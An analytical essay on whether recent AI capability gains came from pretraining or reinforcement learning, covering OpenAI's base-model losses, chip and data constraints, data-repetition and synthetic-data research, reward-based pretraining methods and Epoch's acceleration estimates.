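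When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the Gemini project's leaders, credited improvements in both pretraining and post-training. He wrote that the jump from Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen, with no limit in sight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that pretraining was still giving his company gains, and that RL had begun to give similarly steady ones. Both men were describing their own companies' products, and neither gave a loss figure. OpenAI's base models, apart from GPT-4.5, had hardly improved on GPT-4 by its own measure when Vinyals wrote. If his account is accurate, that plateau was at least partly specific to OpenAI rather than a limit of pretraining.

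Anthropic has published numbers about its pace of development, but none comparable to OpenAI's series. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic used its own models to estimate that the share of its AI research that its model Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. A lab could automate much of its research without making its next base model much better, so this figure doesn't measure progress in pretraining.

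Evidence that would answer this question for Anthropic may exist in a document that isn't public. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent part of 2026 examining the company's internal data and interviewing its researchers. It concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who had seen it.

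Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show other developers how to go faster. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspects that the unredacted version contains losses like OpenAI's, though he says he has no inside information. Anthropic has promised its own analysis. Until it discloses more, outsiders can't tell how much of a doubling in its pace of development comes from pretraining, RL or other sources.

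### Why OpenAI's base models stood still

Reports that scaling had stopped working began to appear in the autumn of 2024, and GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm them when it disappointed many people in February 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from October 2025, reports an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Each earlier numbered GPT had used roughly a hundred times as much as the one before, and on that trend GPT-5 would have used about 10²⁷ FLOP.

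A shortage of chips explains part of this. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for three months. That is around half of OpenAI's GPUs, which it also needed to serve users and run experiments. Transformer cites an estimate that puts the share used for serving models at 44%.

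Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 90 to 100 days. The later H100 is about three times as good, so using a hundred times GPT-4's compute in the same period would take about 800,000 H100s, more chips than OpenAI owned in total. Practical limits were enough to stop the trend. Releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years requires ten times as much compute each year, which You considers unrealistic.

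OpenAI also had a better use for its chips in reasoning models, which could improve performance with less compute. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* in October 2025 that the year's advances had come largely without larger training runs. With this alternative, a company short of chips had little reason to use half of them to train a new base model.

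Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, has proposed a further explanation based on the cost of *using* a large model. He is an outsider inferring this from hardware specifications, since the laboratories don't publish the sizes of their models. To produce text, processors must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory, and this works best when all the parameters fit on a group of chips with very fast links between them. A standard server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes for the parameters alone, and more to keep track of conversations. The developer can spread the model over several servers, but the links between servers are slower, which makes the model slower or more expensive to run.

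RL incurs the same cost, because a developer has to generate every rollout. A very large base model would therefore be expensive both to offer to customers and to train into a reasoning model. Nvidia's newer systems relax the limit considerably by connecting 72 chips in one rack, with more than 13,000 gigabytes of memory in total. Google's own chips were already linked in much larger groups. On Nesov's account, OpenAI could have pretrained bigger models before 2026 but would have struggled to make good use of them. This fits GPT-4.5's brief availability and Google's success with Gemini 3. The explanation is hard to test, though, because a general shortage of chips would have produced much the same pattern.

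The least flattering explanation is that OpenAI tried to improve its base models and struggled. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2025 that a new pretraining effort codenamed Shallotpeat had run into problems, and that OpenAI was refining it into a model called Garlic to catch up with Google. OpenAI was also reportedly applying what it had learned to a newer, bigger model. Based on release dates, outside observers have matched Shallotpeat with GPT-5.2, Garlic with GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, and the bigger model with GPT-5.5, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. The match is consistent with Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, in which the improvement begins at GPT-5.3.

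These explanations are mostly compatible. A company with too few chips, an attractive alternative and an unreliable new recipe would have released roughly the models that OpenAI did. None of these explanations implies a lasting limit on pretraining, because more chips can be built and recipes can be fixed. Transformer argued this at the time, calling the episode a pause, and the losses of 2026 have so far supported that view.

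### Which part of scaling slowed?

Ord distinguishes three things people could mean when they say that pretraining has slowed. They could mean that the scaling law has failed, so extra compute no longer lowers the loss as the formula predicts. They could mean that developers are increasing pretraining compute more slowly than before. Or they could mean that each tenfold increase in compute has less practical value than it used to, even if the loss still falls as predicted.

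There is no good evidence that the scaling law has failed. OpenAI's chart can't test the law properly because it plots losses against dates, and Raschka says he would still love to see them plotted against training FLOP. The losses are consistent with the law, though. GPT-4.5 was larger and had a lower loss than its neighbours, GPT-5 used less compute and did no better, and the loss dropped again once OpenAI's investments in compute and research took effect.

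As a rough guide, Kaplan and colleagues' old exponent of about 0.05 implies that going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 37 times the compute. That is less than the hundredfold increase that used to separate one numbered GPT from the next. The size of the fall since GPT-4 is therefore consistent with the old relationship.

Better methods complicate the picture, since they lower the loss without any extra hardware. A simple way to include them is to multiply compute by an efficiency factor *e*:

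$$L = L_\infty + A\,(e\,C)^{-\alpha}$$

If a lab trains an equally good model with a quarter of its rival's compute, as Suleyman says Microsoft did, its *e* is four times as large as the rival's. Pachocki attributes the drop in 2026 to both research and compute, without saying how much each contributed. Extending OpenAI's curve into the future therefore assumes continued research advances as well as more compute.

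Growth in pretraining compute slowed, and at OpenAI pretraining compute briefly fell between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. You thinks that a hundredfold increase every three years might be feasible, which is still almost fivefold a year. Using Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, that would lower the loss by nearly 8% a year, compared with 11% when compute grew tenfold a year.

It is less clear whether OpenAI has returned to the earlier pace. In 2025 Epoch's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement mentions big bets on pretraining, as well as on RL and alignment. The next few years may not look like 2026. Pachocki describes the acceleration as the result of long-term investments, and a burst of improvement after several quiet years may partly come from accumulated work producing results all at once.

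Developers may also slow down on purpose. At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the quality of its alignment work. Tech Trenches' sceptical commentary *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or could verify the new one. It also notes that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. Whatever the motive for the delay, Anthropic still seems to think frontier pretraining is worthwhile, since it has scheduled another run.

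The practical value of each tenfold increase is the hardest of Ord's three to judge. It looked poor in 2025. You believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, and saw this as "a big disaster". But that compares pretraining with other ways a developer could spend the same money, which had just become much better. A tenfold increase could have been as useful as ever and still a bad purchase that year, because RLVR was new and cheap.

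In its account of 2026, OpenAI links its most impressive results to base models with losses below 0.8, which suggests that the value of pretraining has recovered. But those models also went through far more RL than GPT-4 did, so it is hard to tell how much pretraining contributed. Mowshowitz picks out GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released at least a year apart and whose base models predict OpenAI's code about equally well. Whatever makes GPT-5.5 a better product must come from training after pretraining, lower running costs, or some quality of the base model that loss on code doesn't capture.

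## Will pretraining run out of data?

A bigger training run needs more text as well as more chips, and people write new text much more slowly than companies buy chips. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this point at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. He argued that better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters keep adding compute, but the data isn't growing because "we have but one internet". In the passage transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, he calls data the fossil fuel of AI and predicts that pretraining in its current form will end.

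A year later, Sutskever still described pretraining data as finite, but he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). OpenAI's steep drop in loss came in 2026, so "peak data" had not stopped pretraining from improving by then, though it still could.

### How much text is there?

Researchers who write about the shortage usually cite Epoch AI's estimate of the amount of text on the indexed web, from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024). Villalobos and colleagues put Google's index at about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes up about 4 bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. Their median estimate, from a simulation that lets each of these figures vary, is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range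 from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of that text is junk. Villalobos and colleagues think developers can use between 10% and 40% of the total without hurting the model much. But developers can train on good text more than once, which multiplies the stock by up to five in this estimate. After both adjustments, the "effective" stock is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

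The largest published training sets in 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. If that growth continues, a single training run will use the whole effective stock between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% range), with a median of 2028.

The same team was more pessimistic in 2022. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of ML data?* forecast that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026, most likely in 2024. Epoch later pushed the date back because other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training data than books and scientific papers, and that repeating text did little harm. The forecast depends on how well developers use text as much as on how much text exists, so it could change again.

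Epoch's page still gave the June 2024 figures in May 2026. Later papers sometimes quote them imprecisely. For example, *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman et al., 2026) cites the estimate as predicting that data will run out in 2026, which is the early end of its range.

### What a training run needs

Under the Chinchilla rule, from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, a developer gets the lowest loss for a given amount of compute by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. Combining this with the rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives the number of tokens D for any compute budget C:

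$$C = 6ND, \quad N = \frac{D}{20} \quad\Rightarrow\quad D = \sqrt{\frac{20\,C}{6}}$$

| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters under the rule | Tokens under the rule | Tokens at five times the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 trillion | 41 trillion | 91 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁷ | 6.5 trillion | 129 trillion | 289 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 20 trillion | 410 trillion | 913 trillion |

The compute in the first row is half of the 10²⁷ FLOP that the old trend implied for GPT-5, and its 41 trillion tokens are well within the stock. The 410 trillion tokens in the last row exceed Epoch's central estimate of 300 trillion but are within its range. They are close to the roughly 400 trillion that Epoch projects for 2028.

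The effective stock counts the same text several times, so the amount of distinct text is smaller. If 10% to 40% of the 510 trillion tokens are usable, that leaves between 51 and 204 trillion tokens. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would probably need to repeat little or no text, while a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would have to train on all the usable text between two and eight times.

Demand for text grows only with the square root of compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute needs ten times the tokens. But developers often use more tokens than the rule suggests, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that developers rarely train the models they deploy at the Chinchilla ratio. Meta trained Llama 3 70B at about ten times the ratio. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that if everyone trained at five times the ratio, the stock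 would run out a year earlier, at about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At a hundred times the ratio, it would have run out in 2025, but developers rarely go that far with their largest models.

A sparse, or mixture-of-experts, model has many blocks of parameters but runs only a few of them for each token. Training compute depends on the parameters that run, so the others add capacity with little extra compute. In the scaling law with separate terms for model size and data, this added capacity shrinks the model-size term, and the best use of the remaining compute shifts towards more tokens.

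Sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, probably bring the shortage closer. If an idle parameter were worth as much as an active one, and the two exponents in the scaling law were equal, the best choice would be 20 tokens per *total* parameter. A model that uses a tenth of its parameters would then need 129 trillion tokens for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, instead of 41 trillion. Idle parameters are presumably worth less than active ones, so the real figure should lie somewhere in between.

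A developer without enough text can also make the model bigger without adding data. Epoch calculates that doing this with 300 trillion tokens could be equivalent to increasing compute up to a hundredfold under the Chinchilla rule. After that the loss levels off, because a bigger model doesn't reduce the data term in the scaling law.

### Reading the same text again

The idea that repeating training text is nearly harmless comes from experiments that Muennighoff and colleagues published in 2023. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, they found that up to four passes over the same text worked almost as well as fresh text, and that the benefit of further passes fell quickly.

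In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how a developer should train a model with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They gave their models only 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary settings, the models overfit after too many passes over the text, meaning they memorised the documents and got worse at predicting new ones. Making the model bigger hardly helped, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

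Part of the remedy was much stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero during training and so discourages memorising. For the largest models, the best setting was about 30 times the usual one. With stronger weight decay, the loss fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43 nats, compared with 3.75 for the best ordinary recipe.

The other part was ensembling. Kim and colleagues trained several models on the same text with different random seeds and averaged their predictions. They estimate that the loss would approach 3.17 as the number and size of the models grew without limit. The ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match that. Without extrapolation, the factor was 3.75 for an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models.

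An ensemble takes more compute to run than a single model, but a single model can be trained to retain most of the ensemble's benefit. Kim and colleagues trained one model with 300 million parameters on the original text and on text generated by an ensemble of eight such models. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

They also tried the method on mathematical text, starting from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, while ordinary training on the full 73 billion tokens reached 39.2%. Kim and colleagues call this a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. The comparison somewhat favors their method, because about two-fifths of the improvement over ordinary training on 4 billion tokens came from using smaller batches, and the 73-billion-token run kept the original batch settings.

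Several groups have since built on this work. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) save many versions of a model during training instead of training each member of the ensemble from scratch, and have later versions learn partly from the one before. On 100 million tokens, with 960 passes in total, they report using data 12.9 times as efficiently as a standard baseline, compared with about 10 times for a conventional ensemble. Baron and colleagues found that some recent recipes for repeating data, followed as written, give a higher loss once compute passes a modest level. When they adjusted weight decay and learning rate to the size of the run and added ensembles, the loss kept falling and reached below 3.20, compared with 3.35 under the earlier recipe.

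Weak baselines may explain why some researchers found that diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right, coped much better with repeated data than ordinary models. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the advantage, with losses of 3.60 for diffusion and 3.88 for the ordinary model. When both models were trained with strong weight decay, the ordinary model did slightly better, with a loss of 3.42 compared with 3.48 for diffusion. Hiding some of the input words still helped ordinary models a little, about as much as having 1.3 times the text.

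The main doubt about all these results is whether they hold at larger scale. When Kim and colleagues pretrained models from scratch, they used at most 1.6 billion tokens of text, and a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 25,000 times that. Their fitted curves suggest that the gain stays roughly constant as the data grows, but Kim and colleagues call this analysis preliminary. If a fivefold gain carried over, the same text could support 25 times the compute under the Chinchilla rule. Kim and colleagues say pretraining compute grows fourfold a year, so this would delay the data shortage by a little over two years. Training and combining several models also uses compute, so the actual benefit would be smaller.

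### Images, recordings and private text

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web holds about 300 trillion tokens' worth of images and 1,350 trillion tokens' worth of video, counting each image or second of video as 30 tokens. They conclude that these stocks aren't large enough to prevent a shortage. It is also uncertain how much a model learns about writing proofs or software from a token of video.

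Speech is closer to ordinary text. At 30 tokens per second, Epoch's figure for video implies about 12.5 billion hours of footage. If someone talked at 150 words a minute through all of it, the transcripts would come to about 140 trillion tokens. The real total must be much lower, since many videos have no speech and much of what people say on camera would fail a quality filter. Scientific instruments in fields such as genomics produce far more data than this, but nobody has shown that training on it improves language models in general.

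Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion (10¹⁵) tokens of private text. Using all of it would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but they doubt that anyone will, because doing so would gravely violate users' privacy, the quality is probably low, and competing companies own different parts of it.

Licensing books, journals and newspapers raises fewer privacy problems, but there is less to license. Epoch estimated in 2022 that there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, roughly half of it from curated sources such as books and papers. That half, about 5 trillion tokens, is an eighth of what a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs. Licensing may still be worthwhile for specialised knowledge that the open web lacks.

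Paying people to write is worse value. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

### Text written by models

Models can generate very large amounts of text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. It is unclear whether a new model would learn anything from this text.

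In 2023 Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse, a problem that arises when each model learns only from the output of the one before. The text becomes more uniform and less realistic with each generation, and rare material disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in one document out of 10,000, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 10,000 documents for its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case neither the successor nor any later model in the chain can learn it.

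Developers can keep the human text, though. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that training on a mixture of real and generated text can avoid the collapse. Kim and colleagues consider this the most optimistic earlier work, but point out that its comparisons didn't hold compute or data equal. In their own test, a model with 300 million parameters generated text, and a new model of the same size trained on both that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model's loss was about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best single model of that size trained without generated text.

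One explanation for this gain is that the second model combines what its teacher learned from the text with what it learns directly, much as a small ensemble would. The teacher had no information beyond the original text, so the procedure gets more out of that text without adding any facts.

A developer can ask a model to rewrite a badly written web page as a clear explanation or a set of questions and answers. The facts come from the page instead of the model's memory, so rare facts are more likely to be kept. Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which data derived from the original corpus made training more efficient. But rewriting has a similar limit, because a rewritten page can't contain a fact that was missing from the original unless the model adds it, and the added fact may be wrong.

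Models can produce new training data most reliably where a program can check it. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues considered synthetic data proven only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and programming. A developer has a model attempt many problems, discards the attempts that fail, and trains on the rest. This is very close to RL, with an update that gives each successful attempt a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of 0. The data looks like ordinary text when it enters the corpus, but it was selected using a reward.

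### How reinforcement learning gets into the corpus

Developers also add the output of RL-trained models directly to the training data. Mid-training mixes such as Olmo 3's include written-out reasoning. People tend to publish finished proofs without their failed attempts, so the obvious source of this reasoning is a model that RL has already taught to produce it.

DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-14B, an Alibaba base model, to imitate text written by its RL-trained model, DeepSeek-R1. The resulting model reasons at length, although DeepSeek didn't train it with RL. If a developer includes the same kind of text in mid-training, the next base model gains some of the benefit, and people comparing base models will attribute it to pretraining.

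The quantities are small by the standards of pretraining. If the roughly 5.3 million rollouts from DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training averaged 5,000 tokens each, they would total about 27 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the 41 trillion in the Chinchilla example. But they would equal more than a quarter of the 100 billion tokens in one of Olmo 3's mid-training runs, and mid-training is the stage where developers put their most valuable text.

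Some of this text enters the training data unintentionally, when people post chatbots' answers and code written by AI agents on the web and later crawls collect them. The models that rewrite web pages have usually had some RL too, because a base model doesn't follow instructions reliably. The largest labs don't publish their corpora, so outsiders can't measure how much text comes from any of these sources.

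RL could matter to pretraining even if developers kept the output of RL-trained models out of the corpus. OpenAI thinks its models could produce an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, much as they recently began solving open problems in mathematics. Those would be reasoning models, which are trained with RL, so a developer who had never used RL would have to make the advances some other way.

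### Rewarding a model for predicting text

Some researchers have gone further and put reward into pretraining itself. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) have the model write a chain of thought before it predicts the next token. The model gets a reward of 1 if its prediction matches the actual text and 0 otherwise. The text supplies the answer, so nobody has to write problems or label anything. The researchers contrast this "cherry cake", in which reward is part of pretraining, with LeCun's "cherry-on-top cake".

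They used 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions, and trained only on tokens that were hard to predict. The trained model correctly predicted 23.8% of the hardest tokens in a test set, compared with 20.4% for the original model predicting in the ordinary way. It also improved on general benchmarks, rising from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

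The method takes far more compute per token of text than ordinary pretraining, which learns from every token in a single pass. For each token, the model made eight attempts of up to about 8,000 tokens each, so it could generate about 64,000 tokens to learn from one. Dong and colleagues also started with a model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, so their result depends on earlier RL and doesn't show that the method would work on an ordinary base model.

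Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, did start with base models. Their reward measures how much a thought improves the prediction:

$$r = \log p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text, thought}) - \log p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text})$$

In the earlier example about the kettle, a thought that raised the probability of "tea" from 0.4 to 0.6 would get a reward of 0.41, and one that lowered it to 0.3 would get −0.29. The starting probability of 0.4 comes from a slightly older, averaged copy of the model that predicts without a thought. On average, the reward equals the amount by which the thought reduces the loss, so this form of RL has the same goal as pretraining.

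Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied RLP to a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model as a last phase of pretraining. Its average score on a set of mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary pretraining on the same text raised it only to 30.9%. Writing the thoughts takes extra compute, but they report that the advantage remained when they gave ordinary pretraining 35 times as much data to compensate. After identical fine-tuning and RLVR, the RLP model was still ahead, 42.5% to 39.9%.

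The results for a larger model, with 12 billion parameters, are less consistent. RLP raised its average from 42.8% to 61.3% before any further training. After fine-tuning and RLVR, the model with RLP scored higher than the one without it on the main science average, but lower on the average over four runs (64.8% versus 66.9%).

Other work uses larger pieces of text or changes the reward. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has the model reason about the next *segment* of a document. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) treats the ordinary pretraining loss as a special case of a reward objective. A little algebra shows how this can be. Averaged over the tokens a model might choose, the RL update is

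$$\sum_{a} \pi(a)\, r(a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a)$$

where *a* is a possible next token. If the reward is 1/π(*a*) for the token that actually comes next and zero for all the others, the probabilities cancel. What remains is the gradient of the log-probability of the correct token, which is exactly the pretraining update.

### What is left without reinforcement learning?

A developer who used no RL, and no text from models trained with it, would still have plenty of data. By Epoch's central estimate, human text, with repetition, could support compute growth from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to about 5 × 10²⁸ under the Chinchilla rule. That is about three years of growth at the pace Epoch's Josh You considers feasible, a hundredfold every three years. Training on five times as many tokens per parameter would cut this to about a year and a half, and developers already beyond 5 × 10²⁶ have less time. Stronger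 weight decay, ensembles and bigger models could extend the growth without RL.

Such a developer would mainly lack checked solutions and long worked reasoning. These make up a small part of the corpus, but they are scarce in human writing and probably help a lot with mathematics and programming. Leaving them out might barely change the loss on general web text.

Freezing today's RL methods would do much less damage. Existing reasoning models could continue to generate and check text, and developers could apply the same methods to each new base model to get better text. Silver and Sutton warn that any fixed way of making synthetic data soon falls behind, but this applies less here because the model generating the data would keep improving. Developers would still need a growing supply of problems with checkable answers.

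Methods such as RLP weaken the original argument's premise that reward is scarce, since any document can provide a reward. But they are new RL methods, even if developers use them during pretraining and without human labels, so gains from them can't show that pretraining can advance without RL.

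## How much of the progress since 2024 came from reinforcement learning?

The argument for relying on pretraining rests on the premise that pretraining produced most of the growth in AI capability so far. The simplest way to test this on recent models is to find a case where a developer applied RL without changing the base model and measured how much performance improved.

### The same base model, before and after

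The clearest case is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base using only RL and published in January 2025. During training, the share of problems it solved in a single attempt on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American competition for strong high school math students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% (77.9% in a later revision of the paper). Pretraining produced the base model, but it can't explain the improvement, because no pretraining took place between the two scores.

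Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Anson Ho and Arden Berg, 2025) explains that the finished products, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, make a worse comparison because V3 had learned partly from an earlier version of R1, and R1 went through supervised fine-tuning as well as RL. R1-Zero avoids both problems, but its result is narrow because DeepSeek rewarded it for solving problems much like those in the test. Its answers also grew longer during training, so its higher score partly reflects more computation per question.

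OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 are a better-known but less certain pair. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by the AI and chip industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis, describes o1 as GPT-4o after RL, with the greatest benefits in subjects where a program can verify the answer. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord reads OpenAI's chart as showing that accuracy on AIME problems rose from about 26% to 88% over the RL training of o1 and its successor, o3.

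*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), also for SemiAnalysis, makes the stronger claim that OpenAI used GPT-4o's base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that post-training and RL compute alone drove its gains for 18 months. The claim comes from industry analysts, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. Ho and Berg consider it very possible that o3 came from GPT-4.1 instead. OpenAI also lists GPT-5.1's knowledge cutoff as September 2024, four months after it released GPT-4o, so it presumably trained the model on newer text at some point, even if it didn't start from scratch.

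OpenAI's published losses support a weaker version of the claim. The text of OpenAI's post gives no loss for GPT-4o or o3, but both came out during the flat stretch that Mowshowitz sees between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Cotra and Denain (2026) estimate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's base models fell by about 0.022 nats a year from 2022 to early 2026. At that rate, the drop between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would have been about 0.05 nats.

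METR's time horizon rose much faster. It is the length of programming task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The table combines OpenAI's losses with the horizons reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Step | Fall in loss (nats per token) | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 0.08 | 8-fold (30 seconds to 4 minutes) |
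| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | about 0.05, from the trend | 45-fold (4 minutes to 3 hours) |

After GPT-4, loss fell by less but ability rose by much more, so most of that gain probably came from something the loss doesn't measure. If OpenAI didn't correct its chart for the change of tokenizer, the true fall was larger than 0.05, but it would have to be much larger to change this conclusion.

Pretraining and better harnesses may also explain some of the progress. A harness is the software around a model that lets it run code, read files and use other tools. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge. METR's longer tasks depend on a harness, and a better one can lengthen a model's time horizon without any more training.

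### What sped up when reasoning models appeared

OpenAI might be a special case, but Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) covers the whole field. It fits eight curves to each of four measures of capability, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date.

A flexible curve can match past data well and still forecast badly. Epoch therefore fitted each curve only to earlier models and checked its predictions for the next six months. It then added one more release to the data, refitted the curve and checked again.

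Fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and to all other models gave the best forecasts on three of the four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score; METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale; and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves forecast nearly as well, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for any particular rate.

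The exception was WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks in which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. A single straight line fitted the WeirdML data best. Epoch suggests that developers haven't aimed their RL at this kind of setup, which would be consistent with RL causing the acceleration elsewhere. But the data include only about a year of models from before reasoning models appeared, so Epoch could easily have missed a change.

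Epoch warns that the three measures showing acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, which laboratories have targeted and which suit RL unusually well. Across a wider set of benchmarks, Ho and Berg found that reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10%. It barely helped with writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. Since most benchmarks use self-contained tasks with clear answers, the share of ordinary work that gained nothing is probably higher than 10%.

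The timing suggests that reasoning models contributed to the progress, but it doesn't show how much came from RL. Epoch notes that developers did more RL, lengthened chains of thought and used more computation on each answer within the same few months. Developers also tended to build reasoning models on their best base models, and Epoch's comparison doesn't control for the base model. Kourabi and Patel, who credit OpenAI's gains to post-training, say that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained significantly from pretraining in the same period.

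Sometimes a gain from pretraining one model reaches users through another. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relays a SemiAnalysis report from late 2024 about Claude 3.5 Opus, a large model that Anthropic had trained but not released. According to the report, Anthropic used Opus to write training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help score Sonnet's outputs. If so, pretraining Opus improved Sonnet even though Sonnet's own pretraining hadn't changed, and anyone comparing versions of Sonnet would have credited the improvement to post-training.

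### Two ways to divide the gain

RL made long chains of thought useful, so it isn't obvious how much of the improvement came from the training and how much from the extra reasoning. Some researchers credit RL with the whole improvement, while others credit it only with what remains after subtracting the effect of writing more tokens. Using the same data, Ho and Berg calculate that about half the improvement came from training, while Ord calculates that most of it came from longer reasoning.

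Ho and Berg first ask how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They take a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fit an S-shaped curve to their benchmark scores and pretraining compute. Then they find the compute C* at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, and divide it by the compute C₀ that the developer actually spent on the model without reasoning training:

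$$\text{score} \approx \sigma(a + b \log C), \qquad \text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C^*}{C_0}$$

Here σ is the S-shaped function, and *a* and *b* are fitted constants. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the estimated gain from GPT-4o to o1 is about ninefold. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the estimates range from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. A tenfold gain is half, on a logarithmic scale, of the hundredfold increase in compute that used to separate one numbered GPT from the next. Ho and Berg think the reasoning training behind this gain added less than 20% to the training compute.

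Ho and Berg find that reasoning training and longer reasoning contributed roughly equally to the compute-equivalent gain. They separate the two using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with "extended thinking" on or off while its parameters stay the same. They assume that it is Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the October 2024 version) with reasoning training added. The improvement from 3.5 to 3.7 with thinking off then measures the effect of the training, and the further improvement with thinking on measures the effect of longer reasoning. Compute-equivalent gains multiply, so an even split of a tenfold gain would give each part a factor of about 3.2.

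They also note that, even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Part of what they attribute to training therefore comes from longer reasoning.

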